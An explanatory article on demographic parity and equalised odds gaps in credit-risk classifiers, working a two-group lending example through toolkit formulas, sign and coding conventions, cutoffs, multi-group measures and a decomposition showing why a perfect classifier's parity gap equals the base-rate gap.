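# Demographic parity and equalised odds gaps in credit-risk classifiers, and why a perfect classifier can show one

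## Credit-risk classifiers, groups and kinds of error

A credit-risk classifier is a statistical model that predicts whether a loan applicant will repay, based on information such as income, debts and past payments. Lenders use it to decide who gets a loan. People use credit to buy homes and fund businesses, and lenders have at times refused it to whole neighbourhoods because of who lived there. Researchers and regulators therefore check how these models treat different groups, such as women and men or applicants of different races. They compare a few rates across groups, and they agree on how to calculate them but disagree about which ones to compare and what a difference between groups means.

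### From application to decision

A lender starts with records of past customers who either repaid their loans or defaulted. A learning algorithm finds patterns in those records and produces a formula that turns a new applicant's details into a score. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, write this score as s(X) = P(y = 1 | X), the estimated probability that an applicant with characteristics X will repay, where y = 1 means repayment and y = 0 means default. The lender then sets a cutoff and approves everyone whose score is above it.

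Where to put the cutoff depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a loan earns the lender an amount g if the borrower repays and loses it an amount l if the borrower defaults. Lending to someone who repays with probability p then brings in, on average,

p × g − (1 − p) × l,

which is above zero only when p is greater than l / (g + l). If g and l are equal, the cutoff is one half. That is also the cutoff that produces the fewest mistakes, as *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, explains.

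Lenders usually lose much more on a bad loan than they make on a good one, so they require a higher probability of repayment than they would if the two amounts were equal. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, studied 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850. Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for a prime-rate loan, and 82% of people with that score did not default. A lender that breaks even at that score must lose about 4.6 times (82/18) as much on a borrower who defaults as it earns on one who repays.

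### What counts as a default

Whether a borrower has defaulted depends on the definition used. The Basel Committee (2022), which sets international standards for banks, counts a borrower as in default once a material debt is more than 90 days overdue, or sooner if the bank thinks the borrower is unlikely to pay in full unless the bank seizes collateral. Signs that a borrower is unlikely to pay include a bankruptcy filing and a restructuring in which the bank forgives a material part of the debt. National supervisors may extend the 90 days to as many as 180 for retail loans. Banks may also apply the definition to each retail loan separately, so a customer can default on a credit card but not on a mortgage. The EU's *Capital Requirements* regulation, as published on the UK government's legislation site, also uses 90 days but allows 180 only for loans secured by a home or a small firm's premises,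 or for loans to public bodies.

Those are rules for calculating how much capital a bank must hold, and people who build datasets for other purposes often choose differently. In the data that Hardt and colleagues used, a person counted as in default if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account within the following 18 to 24 months. By that measure, 18% of people with a score of 620 defaulted, while their chance of defaulting on one particular new loan was about 2%. The first rate is about nine times as high because it covers every account they hold.

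*Credit Loan Decisions*, a worked example from the open-source fairness toolkit Fairlearn, uses an even looser label. It takes records of 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan in 2005 and labels each customer by whether they missed the next month's payment, which about 22% did. The example treats a missed card payment as a stand-in for default on a personal loan, which is a different kind of debt. Across the seven datasets that Kozodoi and colleagues assembled, default rates range from 4% to 33%. A repayment rate therefore means little unless the reader knows the lender, the product and the label used. Whether the label is fair to every group is a further question.

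### Two groups, four outcomes

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, used to divide applicants into groups for comparison. The term comes from anti-discrimination law. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, lists nine grounds that must not influence a lending decision. A group's base rate is the share of its applicants who repay.

In this example, Groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each. In Group A 900 applicants repay and in Group B 800 do, so the base rates are 0.90 and 0.80. Every applicant either repays or defaults, and the classifier either approves or refuses them, which makes four possible outcomes.

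| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 810 | 640 |
| Repayers refused | 90 | 160 |
| Defaulters approved | 40 | 70 |
| Defaulters refused | 60 | 130 |
| **Approval rate** | 850 / 1,000 = 0.85 | 710 / 1,000 = 0.71 |
| **True positive rate** | 810 / 900 = 0.90 | 640 / 800 = 0.80 |
| **False positive rate** | 40 / 100 = 0.40 | 70 / 200 = 0.35 |
| **Error rate** | 130 / 1,000 = 0.13 | 230 / 1,000 = 0.23 |

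For a refused applicant, "repayer" means someone who would have repaid. A real lender could not fill in the rows for refused applicants, because they had no loan to repay, so the example assumes that these outcomes are known.

A group's approval rate is the share of its applicants whom the classifier approves. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of the group's repayers whom it approves, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the group's defaulters whom it approves. The error rate is the share of the group's applicants whom the classifier gets wrong, either by refusing a repayer or by approving a defaulter.

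The lender makes 70 bad loans in Group B and 40 in Group A, but the FPR is lower in Group B because it is measured as a share of defaulters, and Group B has twice as many. Among people who would repay, the classifier refuses one in ten in Group A and one in five in Group B.

"Positive" here means repayment. In much work on loan default it means default, and *Classification* warns that this switch often causes confusion. In Fairlearn's example, a false positive is a repayer whom the model classifies as a defaulter. The first model in that example has a false positive rate of 0.21 and a false negative rate of 0.19. With repayment as the positive outcome, the same model has a TPR of 0.79 (it approves 79% of repayers) and an FPR of 0.19 (it approves 19% of defaulters). A reader who compares false positive rates from two papers without checking which outcome each treats as positive may be comparing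 refused repayers with approved defaulters.

### Who pays for a mistake

When a lender refuses someone who would have repaid, it forgoes the interest. The applicant may lose much more, such as the chance to buy a home or start a business, and in the United States the application itself can lower their credit score by up to five points. When a lender approves someone who then defaults, it loses money it has lent, and the borrower is left with a debt, a much lower credit score and more difficulty borrowing in future. Kozodoi and colleagues argue that a default can be worse for the client than a refusal. Lending therefore differs from college admission, which they give as an example of a decision where applicants clearly prefer one outcome.

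The error rate ignores these differences because it counts every mistake equally. If the lender in the example had approved all 2,000 applicants, its error rate would have been 0.10 in Group A and 0.20 in Group B, lower than the classifier's in both groups. But if a bad loan costs 4.6 times as much as a refused repayer, as at the 620 cutoff, the classifier's mistakes in Group A cost the lender as much as refusing 272 repayers, compared with 456 if it had approved everyone. In Group B the figures are 479 and 911. A lender with those costs would prefer the classifier despite its higher error rate. The error rate is similarly misleading in the Taiwanese data, where a model that predicts that nobody will default is right about 78% of customers but identifies no defaulters.

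A single cost figure for the lender also doesn't show how the harm from errors is distributed among applicants. Group B has fewer repayers than Group A, yet 160 of them are denied loans, compared with 90 in Group A. *Classification* raises the question of who is harmed by misclassification, and notes the concern that error rates are often higher for groups that were already disadvantaged.

### Why leaving out the protected attribute is not enough

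Leaving race, sex and age out of a classifier's inputs doesn't necessarily remove the information they carry, because other features can predict them. Hardt and colleagues call this problem redundant encodings. Researchers call leaving the attributes out "fairness through unawareness", mostly when criticising it. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), of the lender Upstart, lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as inputs that can carry the same information as a protected attribute. The length of someone's credit history is useful to a lender but could also reveal their age.

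Many inputs together can reveal a person's group even if each is only a weak clue. *Classification* gives the example of visiting the website Pinterest, which once had a slight correlation with being female in the United States. One such clue is nearly useless, but a browsing history contains many. Suppose each input follows a bell curve in both groups, the two averages are a fifth of a standard deviation apart, the inputs are independent and the groups are equal in size. You could then guess a person's group correctly 54% of the time from one input, 69% from 25 and 84% from 100. A model that would have used the protected attribute can therefore infer it from the remaining inputs and make much the same decisions. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls unawareness ineffective for this reason.

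An input can also reveal group membership for only a few people. Sharma imagines an input that is 0 for everyone outside a group and 1 for a few of its members. On average it predicts group membership poorly, but a value of 1 identifies a member with certainty, and a flexible model can single those members out. Sharma therefore tests an input by its most revealing value or range of values instead of its overall correlation with the group.

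How much of this happens in actual credit data is less clear than the general argument suggests. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) removed gender from the Taiwanese card data and trained models to predict it from the other inputs. The best model had an area under the curve of 0.65, meaning that it would rank a randomly chosen woman and man correctly 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Age and marital status were the most predictive inputs, though credit limits and recent bills also carried some signal. The paper treats this as proof of structural bias, which seems too strong, because 0.65 is modest and the twelve credit models in the same study showed almost no difference between men and women on the standard fairness measures. The inputs held some information about gender, but predicting gender from them cannot show whether the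 credit models used that information to anyone's disadvantage.

Group differences can also remain because an input that helps predict repayment differs between groups. Hardt and colleagues contrast income with the languages an applicant speaks at home. Home languages may indicate an applicant's group and add nothing more about repayment, so a lender could drop them without losing any legitimate information. Income may also differ between groups, but it bears directly on whether a person can pay. Dropping it would mean ignoring what applicants earn, and as long as the lender uses it, the groups' scores will tend to differ.

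The classifier in the example could approve 85% of Group A and 71% of Group B without using group membership. The lower rate for Group B might reflect worse treatment, a real difference in the share of applicants who can repay, a score that predicts less well for one group than for the other, or some combination of these.

American law is unsettled on the same point. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, long barred lending policies with discriminatory effects unless the lender had a legitimate business justification. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed this "effects test" effective 21 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Two organisations sued to undo the change on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback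 of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. Lawyers and statisticians alike disagree over what a difference between two groups' rates shows about how a lender has treated them.

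## How the two gaps are calculated

Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in every group. Equalised odds requires the same approval rate among repayers in every group, and also among defaulters. The demographic parity difference and the equalised odds difference measure how far a classifier is from meeting these conditions. Software libraries and credit studies combine the gaps for repayers and defaulters in several ways, and some of the results can be zero even when the classifier doesn't satisfy equalised odds.

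### The conditions and the differences

Let A be an applicant's group, Y the outcome (1 for repayment, 0 for default) and Ŷ the decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal). Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, part of the toolkit's user guide, defines demographic parity as statistical independence between the decision and the group. Knowing an applicant's group then tells you nothing about whether the classifier will approve them:

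P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1) for every group a.

The vertical bar means "given that", so the left-hand side is group a's approval rate. The condition does not involve repayment, so even a classifier that predicts every outcome correctly can fail to meet it.

Equalised odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed in their paper on equality of opportunity, requires independence within each outcome:

Equalised odds requires that P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y) for every group a, and for both y = 1 and y = 0.

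The left-hand side is the group's TPR when y is 1 and its FPR when y is 0. Kozodoi and colleagues call demographic parity "independence" and equalised odds "separation", which are also common names.

With two groups, each gap is the absolute difference between two rates. In the running example, the classifier approves 0.85 of Group A and 0.71 of Group B, so the demographic parity difference is

|0.85 − 0.71| = 0.14.

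The TPR gap is |0.90 − 0.80| = 0.10 and the FPR gap is |0.40 − 0.35| = 0.05.

Neither demographic parity nor equalised odds guarantees the other. Fairlearn's guide is wrong to describe equalised odds as stricter, because its own formula for equalised odds does not require equal approval rates. Suppose the classifier approved 90% of repayers and 40% of defaulters in both groups. It would meet equalised odds exactly, yet it would approve 850 people in Group A and 800 in Group B, because Group B has more defaulters. The demographic parity difference would be 0.05. A lender could also meet demographic parity by approving the same share of each group, but fail equalised odds by refusing a larger share of one group's repayers.

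### One name for several numbers

Equalised odds involves two gaps, which have to be combined to give a single figure. Fairlearn's function for the equalised odds difference returns the larger gap by default, which is 0.10 in the running example. An optional setting returns the mean, 0.075. *An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems* (Giang, Doan and colleagues, 2024) adds the gaps, which gives 0.15. This sum ranges from 0 to 2, while the larger gap and the mean cannot exceed 1. Two studies that report 0.15 and 0.10 may therefore have found the same degree of inequality.

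Those three versions drop the sign of each gap before combining them. Kozodoi and colleagues do it in a different order. Their measure of separation, with the two groups labelled A and B, is

SP = ½ |(FPR of B − FPR of A) + (FNR of A − FNR of B)|,

where FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of repayers whom the classifier refuses. Since FNR is 1 − TPR, the second bracket equals the TPR of B minus the TPR of A. SP is therefore the average of two signed gaps, with the sign removed only at the end. In the running example both rates are higher in Group A, so SP is 0.075, the same as the mean.

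The results differ when the gaps point in opposite directions. Suppose the classifier approved 90% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in Group A, but 80% of repayers and 40% of defaulters in Group B. Subtracting B from A gives a TPR gap of +0.10 and an FPR gap of −0.10, so

SP = ½ |0.10 − 0.10| = 0.

Yet this classifier makes both kinds of error more often for Group B, refusing twice the share of repayers and approving more of the people who will default. A model that had learned mostly from Group A's records might well behave like this, and a measure of equalised odds should detect it. Kozodoi and colleagues describe SP as an average absolute difference, but their formula calculates something else.

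Half the sum of a group's TPR and FPR is the approval rate it would have if exactly half its applicants repaid. The signed average therefore compares groups' approval rates as if they all had a base rate of one half, so it resembles demographic parity more than equalised odds.

AIF360, another open-source fairness toolkit, has separate functions for the larger gap, the mean of the absolute gaps and the signed average. Only the first has "equalized odds" in its name. The other two are called `average_abs_odds_difference` and `average_odds_difference`, and the documentation for both states that 0 indicates equality of odds. The example above shows that this is wrong for the signed average. A user complained about it on AIF360's public issue tracker in April 2024, under a title calling the metric "wrongly represented as an equalized odds relaxation". The documentation for Holistic AI's `holisticai.bias.metrics.average_odds_diff`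 gives the same signed formula and describes values between −0.1 and 0.1 as acceptable, so the classifier that is worse for Group B in both respects would get a perfect result.

Fairlearn's developers noticed the problem when a contributor proposed adding an average like AIF360's. In the discussion of the code change, *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*, one developer was "very surprised" that the differences could cancel in AIF360's average. They settled on the optional mean of absolute gaps instead. That mean can still obscure a large gap if the other gap is small, and one participant said they would generally advise people to compute the two error rates separately.

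Another variant reverses the sign of one term. *About Algorithmic Fairness*, the documentation for Fidelity's Jurity library, defines "average odds" as ½[(FPR₁ − FPR₂) + (TPR₂ − TPR₁)], where the subscripts are the group numbers. With Group A as group 1, the running example gives ½(0.05 − 0.10) = −0.025. Gaps in the same direction offset each other, so a classifier whose approval rates for repayers and defaulters were both ten percentage points higher in Group A than in Group B would score zero.

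Each pair of numbers in this table's headings gives the TPR gap and then the FPR gap. Each gap is Group A's rate minus Group B's.

| How the gaps are combined | Running example (+0.10, +0.05) | Opposite directions (+0.10, −0.10) | Same direction (+0.10, +0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger absolute gap (Fairlearn's default) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mean of absolute gaps | 0.075 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sum of absolute gaps (Giang and colleagues) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
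| Signed average, sign removed at the end (Kozodoi and colleagues) | 0.075 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Jurity's average, sign removed (Fidelity) | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0 |

### Which outcome counts as positive

All these figures also depend on whether the analyst codes repayment or default as the positive outcome (1). The table below shows the running example under both codings.

| | Repayment coded 1 | Default coded 1 |
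|---|---|---|
| "Selection rate", A and B | Approvals: 0.85, 0.71 | Refusals: 0.15, 0.29 |
| "True positive rate", A and B | Repayers approved: 0.90, 0.80 | Defaulters refused: 0.60, 0.65 |
| "False positive rate", A and B | Defaulters approved: 0.40, 0.35 | Repayers refused: 0.10, 0.20 |
| Demographic parity difference | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Equalised odds difference | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.10 | 0.05 |
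| Ratio of selection rates | 0.84 | 0.52 |

Switching the positive class from repayment to default leaves the demographic parity difference unchanged, because each group's refusal rate is one minus its approval rate. The equalised odds difference also stays the same, because it is the larger of the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate gaps, and the switch only swaps their labels. The equal opportunity difference can change because it uses only the TPR gap, which compares repayers before the switch and defaulters after it.

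Fairlearn's example on the Taiwanese card data treats default as the positive outcome. Adding an equal opportunity measure would therefore show whether the model identifies defaulters equally well among women and men, but not whether creditworthy women and men had the same chance of a loan.

Giang and colleagues use both codings in one study. Good credit is the positive class in their German and Central Asian datasets, but default is the positive class in the Taiwanese one. For a fifth dataset, from a 2009 data-mining competition, they state that bad credit is the positive class and list 2.83 positive cases for each negative one. That would mean about 74% of the customers were bad risks, far above the 4% to 33% in the datasets Kozodoi and colleagues used, so the coding may be the other way round. Readers cannot compare the study's equal opportunity figures across datasets without first working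 out which customers each figure compares.

The sign of a measure can also mislead when 1 codes the unfavourable outcome. In Holistic AI, a negative average indicates bias against the first group. With default coded as 1 and Group A entered first, the running example gives −0.075, which would indicate bias against Group A even though the classifier refuses Group A's repayers less often. AIF360 reduces this risk by having users specify which label is favourable.

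### Differences and ratios

Yeh and colleagues (2024) describe two common ways to measure the degree of unfairness when two groups' rates are unequal. The first subtracts one rate from the other. The second divides the smaller rate by the larger, so 1 means equality and lower values mean more inequality.

In the running example, the ratio of approval rates is 0.71 / 0.85, or 0.84, and the ratio of refusal rates is 0.15 / 0.29, or 0.52. It is therefore accurate to say either that Group B's approval rate is 84% of Group A's or that its refusal rate is almost double Group A's. The best-known legal threshold for a ratio, the four-fifths rule from US employment law, applies to selection rates, so a lender with these figures would pass on approvals but fail if someone applied the rule to refusals.

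The ratio version of equalised odds also depends on which outcome is coded as 1. Fairlearn's function takes the smaller of the TPR ratio and the FPR ratio. With repayment coded as 1, these are 0.80 / 0.90 and 0.35 / 0.40, so the result is 0.875. With default coded as 1, the result is 0.50, because the FPR is then the share of repayers the classifier refuses, which is 10% in Group A and 20% in Group B.

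A difference avoids this problem but doesn't reflect how common approval is. If a lender approved 16% of one group and 2% of another for a premium card, the difference would be 0.14, as in the running example, but people in the first group would be eight times as likely to get the card. The difference measures how many more people per hundred the lender approves in one group, while the ratio compares an individual's chances. It therefore makes sense to publish the underlying rates so that readers can calculate either.

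The gap's sign can also be lost or reversed, depending on the formula. AIF360 subtracts the privileged group's approval rate from the unprivileged group's, which gives −0.14 if Group B is the unprivileged one. Giang and colleagues subtract in the opposite order and get +0.14. AIF360's ratio, which it calls disparate impact, always divides the unprivileged group's rate by the privileged group's, so it can exceed 1, unlike Fairlearn's.

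### Moving the cutoff

A score by itself has no approval rate, TPR or FPR. Those exist only once the lender chooses a cutoff, and Kozodoi and colleagues accordingly define each of their criteria "at a cutoff". Suppose the lender in the running example kept the same scores but considered a lower cutoff and a higher one:

| | Lower cutoff | Cutoff in the example | Higher cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, A and B | 0.962, 0.902 | 0.85, 0.71 | 0.55, 0.33 |
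| TPR, A and B | 0.98, 0.94 | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.60, 0.40 |
| FPR, A and B | 0.80, 0.75 | 0.40, 0.35 | 0.10, 0.05 |
| Demographic parity difference | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Equalised odds difference | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The equalised odds difference quadruples from the lowest cutoff to the highest, though the model is the same. At the lowest cutoff it comes from the gap among defaulters, and at the other two from the gap among repayers. The gaps are all zero if a lender approves everyone or refuses everyone, so they don't keep growing as the cutoff rises. The measured gaps can therefore rise or fall when a lender tightens its standards in a recession, even if it doesn't retrain the model.

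One way round this is to compare groups over every possible cutoff. As the cutoff moves, each group's pairs of FPR and TPR trace out a line called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Giang and colleagues include a measure called ABROCA, which is the area between two groups' curves:

ABROCA = ∫ |ROC of one group at t − ROC of the other at t| dt, for t from 0 to 1,

where t is the FPR and the height of each curve is the TPR. A value of 0 means that the scores separate repayers from defaulters equally well in both groups.

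Two groups can have identical ROC curves, and so an ABROCA of zero, but different FPRs and TPRs at the same cutoff, for instance because both repayers and defaulters in one group tend to score lower. Responsibly's *Demo*, a worked analysis of American FICO credit scores, plots each group's FPR and TPR against the cutoff and finds that a single cutoff produces different rates across groups. ABROCA is useful for judging scores before anyone sets a cutoff, but the decision an applicant receives depends on the cutoff the lender uses.

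### More than two groups

With several groups, the gap is usually the highest rate minus the lowest. *Group Fairness Metrics*, an online tutorial, applies this rule to made-up hiring data in which a model selects 23% of men, 15% of women and 11% of non-binary applicants. The demographic parity difference is 0.12, which is the rate for men minus the rate for non-binary applicants. It would be the same if the rate for women were anywhere between the other two. As the tutorial points out, readers can't tell from the difference alone which groups differ or what their rates are.

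For equalised odds, Fairlearn subtracts the lowest group TPR from the highest, does the same for FPR, and returns the larger difference. The two differences may involve different pairs of groups. Fairlearn's guide has an example with 18 records in three groups, a, b and c, where the equalised odds difference is 1.0, the largest possible value. That result depends on just three people whose true outcome is 0. The classifier predicts 1 for the two in group a and 0 for the one in group b, so the groups' FPRs are 1 and 0. The TPR gap, between groups b and c, is only 0.20. Small groups can dominate the result because the rule uses only the most extreme rates and ignores group size, so a reader needs confidence intervals to interpret it.

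Fairlearn can also compare each group's rate with the rate for all applicants and return the largest difference. In the running example, the overall approval rate is 1,560 / 2,000, or 0.78. Each group's rate differs from this by 0.07, so the demographic parity difference falls from 0.14 to 0.07. A large group moves the overall rate towards its own rate, which makes the difference between the two look small.

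*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) treats every combination of protected attributes as a separate group, so two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups would make 40. Checking each attribute alone could miss a low approval rate for, say, older women from one ethnic group. But using more groups leaves fewer people in each. Adding a group to a comparison also can't lower the highest-minus-lowest figure, so a lender that examines 40 groups will tend to report a larger gap than one that examines two.

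Grazioso and colleagues extend the rule to decisions with more than two results. One of their examples is a bank that assigns applicants to a micro-loan, standard credit or a premium line. Demographic parity then requires every group to have the same share of people at each level, and the gap is the largest difference between any two groups at any level. Suppose a bank refuses 20% of applicants in each of two groups. It gives 10% of the first group a micro-loan, 50% standard credit and 20% a premium line. In the second group, the figures are 40%, 35% and 5%. Comparing only approvals and refusals would show no gap, but the gap across levels is 0.30, from the micro-loans. For equalised odds, the extended measure makes the same comparison among people with the same true outcome.

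The paper also tests what happens when analysts reduce such decisions to one category against all the others. It uses census records sorted into three classes by income and education, and student records sorted by whether people dropped out, remained enrolled or graduated. It finds that reducing the categories this way understates disparities by up to 0.40. That maximum is for predictive parity, which compares how often predictions are correct. For demographic parity, the largest understatement in the main results is 0.30.

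Much of the shortfall comes from looking at only one category. In the census data, the full measure gives a demographic parity gap between women and men of 0.32. Measured separately for each category, the same model's gaps are 0.05, 0.32 and 0.27, so taking the largest of the three gives the full figure. Neither dataset concerns lending, but a bank could miss a gap in the same way if it checked who gets any loan without also checking who gets the good loans.

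### From a table of decisions to the two gaps

For a yes-or-no decision, calculating both gaps requires a table with one row per applicant and three columns: the applicant's group, whether they repaid, and whether the classifier approved them.

```
for each group g:
    approval[g] = average of approved, over everyone in g
    TPR[g]      = average of approved, over people in g with repaid = 1
    FPR[g]      = average of approved, over people in g with repaid = 0

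demographic_parity_difference = max(approval) - min(approval)

TPR_gap = max(TPR) - min(TPR)
FPR_gap = max(FPR) - min(FPR)
equalised_odds_difference = max(TPR_gap, FPR_gap)
```

Because approved is 1 or 0, its average is the share of people approved. To study intersecting groups, an analyst can put a combined label such as "woman, under 25" in the group column. If a group contains no defaulters, it has no FPR. The analyst has to leave it out of that comparison and report the omission, since entering a zero would create a false gap.

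A lender can calculate the demographic parity difference on the day it makes its decisions, because the calculation uses only the group and approved columns. To calculate the equalised odds difference, the lender must wait until loans have had time to go bad, and it also needs an outcome for every applicant it refused.

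## Why a perfect classifier can show a demographic parity gap

A perfect classifier approves every applicant who would repay and refuses every applicant who would default. In the running example, it approves the 900 people in Group A and the 800 in Group B who would repay. Its approval rates are 0.90 and 0.80, so its demographic parity difference is 0.10. Its TPR is 1 and its FPR is 0 in both groups, so its equalised odds difference is zero.

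A perfect classifier shows a demographic parity gap whenever base rates differ between groups. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) point out in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that its demographic parity difference is the base-rate gap, because its approval rate in each group equals that group's base rate. With several groups, the difference is the highest base rate minus the lowest. One of Hardt and colleagues' two main objections to demographic parity is that it rules out the ideal predictor when default is correlated with group membership. Equalised odds always allows that predictor. "Perfect" here means only that the decisions match the recorded outcomes, and the records may be wrong or unfair.

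The equalised odds difference is zero only if each group contains both repayers and defaulters. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) consider the extreme case in which the outcome coincides with group membership. Suppose everyone in Group A repaid and everyone in Group B defaulted. The perfect classifier would approve all of Group A and none of Group B, so its demographic parity difference would be 1, the largest possible value. But Group B would have no TPR and Group A no FPR, so the equalised odds difference would be undefined.

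Real classifiers make mistakes, so their approval gaps depend on their errors as well as on the base rates. A short calculation separates the two effects.

### Splitting the approval gap

Write p_A and p_B for the two groups' base rates. The people a lender approves in Group A are the repayers it approves plus the defaulters it approves, so

approval rate of A = p_A × TPR_A + (1 − p_A) × FPR_A,

and likewise for Group B. In the running example, this gives 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.85 for Group A and 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.71 for Group B.

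Now suppose Group B had Group A's base rate of 0.90, but the classifier still approved 80% of its repayers and 35% of its defaulters. Group B's approval rate would be 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.755. Group A's rate is 0.095 higher, and base rates can't explain this part of the gap because both figures use the same one. The other 0.045, from 0.755 down to 0.71, comes from Group B's lower base rate.

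Adding and subtracting the imaginary rate gives the general formula:

approval gap = p_A(TPR_A − TPR_B) + (1 − p_A)(FPR_A − FPR_B) + (p_A − p_B)(TPR_B − FPR_B).

The gap here keeps its sign and equals Group A's approval rate minus Group B's. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, prove this identity. The three terms are the contributions of unequal TPRs, unequal FPRs and unequal base rates. In the running example they are

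0.09 + 0.005 + 0.045 = 0.14.

For the perfect classifier, the terms for TPR and FPR are zero, and the base-rate term is 0.10 × (1 − 0) = 0.10.

About two thirds of the example's gap therefore comes from unequal TPRs and FPRs. The exact split depends on which group's base rate the analyst changes. Giving Group A the base rate of Group B produces 0.08 + 0.01 + 0.05, the same total with a slightly larger share for base rates. The two splits are close here but can differ widely when the groups differ more, so anyone who reports what share of a gap "comes from" base rates should give both.

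### How the parts can cancel

The three terms can have opposite signs, so the approval gap can be zero even when error rates are very unequal. Rivas and Frank construct an extreme case in which half of each group has the positive outcome. In lending terms, the classifier approves all the repayers and none of the defaulters in one group, and all the defaulters and none of the repayers in the other. It meets demographic parity exactly because it approves half of each group, but its TPR is 1 in the first group and 0 in the second.

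If base rates differ, a useful classifier can meet demographic parity only if the other terms cancel the base-rate term. Suppose Group A has the higher base rate and the classifier approves Group B's repayers more often than Group B's defaulters. The base-rate term is then positive, so at least one of the other terms must be negative for the total to be zero. This means the classifier must approve either repayers or defaulters (or both) less often in Group A than in Group B.

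Rivas and Frank observed this in an experiment on Adult, a set of US census records that researchers use to test models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. High incomes are more common among the men in the data than among the women. Rivas and Frank trained logistic regression models, which are standard statistical models for predicting probabilities, under five different limits on the gap between men's and women's average predicted probabilities. They were mainly interested in models that withstand tampering, so they also tested theirs on records they had altered to cause mistakes.

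On the most heavily altered records, the model with the loosest limit predicted a high income for men 15.4 percentage points more often than for women, and its TPR was 9.8 points higher for men. The tightest limit cut the gap in predictions to 0.25 points, but the TPR was then 19.9 points higher for women. A small neural network's TPR gap went from 1.8 points in men's favour to 22.5 points in women's favour.

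These figures are averages of three runs, which varied by about five points near the reversal, so the experiment can't establish how tight the limit must be to cause a reversal. The tightest limit also reduced the logistic regression's balanced accuracy from 70.7% to 59.0%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of high earners and the share of other people classified correctly, so guessing would score 50%.

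### The approval gap under equalised odds

If a classifier satisfies equalised odds, both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR. The terms for unequal error rates disappear, leaving

approval gap = (p_A − p_B)(TPR − FPR).

TPR and FPR both lie between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1, and the approval gap can't exceed the base-rate gap. In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) also proved, by a different route, that a classifier that satisfies equalised odds never has a larger demographic parity gap than the perfect classifier. For the earlier classifier that approved 90% of repayers and 40% of defaulters in both groups, the formula gives an approval gap of 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05.

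An auditor can therefore conclude that a classifier violates equalised odds if its approval gap is larger than the base-rate gap. The running example has an approval gap of 0.14 and a base-rate gap of 0.10, so an auditor could tell from those two figures alone that its TPRs or FPRs were unequal. A smaller approval gap would be inconclusive, because unequal error rates can also narrow the gap.

Among classifiers that satisfy equalised odds, those that are better at separating repayers from defaulters have larger approval gaps. Suppose a lender with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.40 in both groups improved its model until the rates were 0.95 and 0.10. Its demographic parity difference would rise from 0.05 to 0.085, even though its predictions had improved equally for both groups. Without equalised odds, better predictions can widen or narrow the gap. Replacing the running example's classifier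 with a perfect one would reduce the gap from 0.14 to 0.10.

### Why useful classifiers rarely meet both criteria

A classifier that satisfies both demographic parity and equalised odds must have

(p_A − p_B)(TPR − FPR) = 0.

If a classifier satisfies both demographic parity and equalised odds, either the base rates are equal across groups or the TPR equals the FPR. If the TPR equals the FPR, the classifier approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate, so its decisions contain no information about who will repay.

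*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) credits a version of this result for scores to Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) gives another proof for scores, using the same decomposition as the identity above. Better-known theorems of this type concern calibration by group, which means that in every group, applicants with a given score repay at the rate that score predicts.

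*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) proves the result for yes-or-no decisions and illustrates it with an invented bank. The bank has too many mortgage applications to investigate them all, so it uses a classifier to choose which ones to examine. A third of the 6,000 applicants who are experienced workers would repay on time, compared with a tenth of the 2,000 who are young workers. The table shows three of the paper's classifiers, with the figure for experienced workers first in each pair.

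| Classifier | TPR | FPR | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No better than chance | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| Satisfies equalised odds | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.43, 0.34 |
| Satisfies demographic parity | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.10, 0.26 | 0.30, 0.30 |

Only the classifier that is no better than chance satisfies both criteria. The one that satisfies equalised odds selects experienced workers more often because more of them would repay. The one that satisfies demographic parity selects the same share of repayers in each group, but it equalises the overall selection rates by selecting young defaulters more than two and a half times as often as experienced ones.

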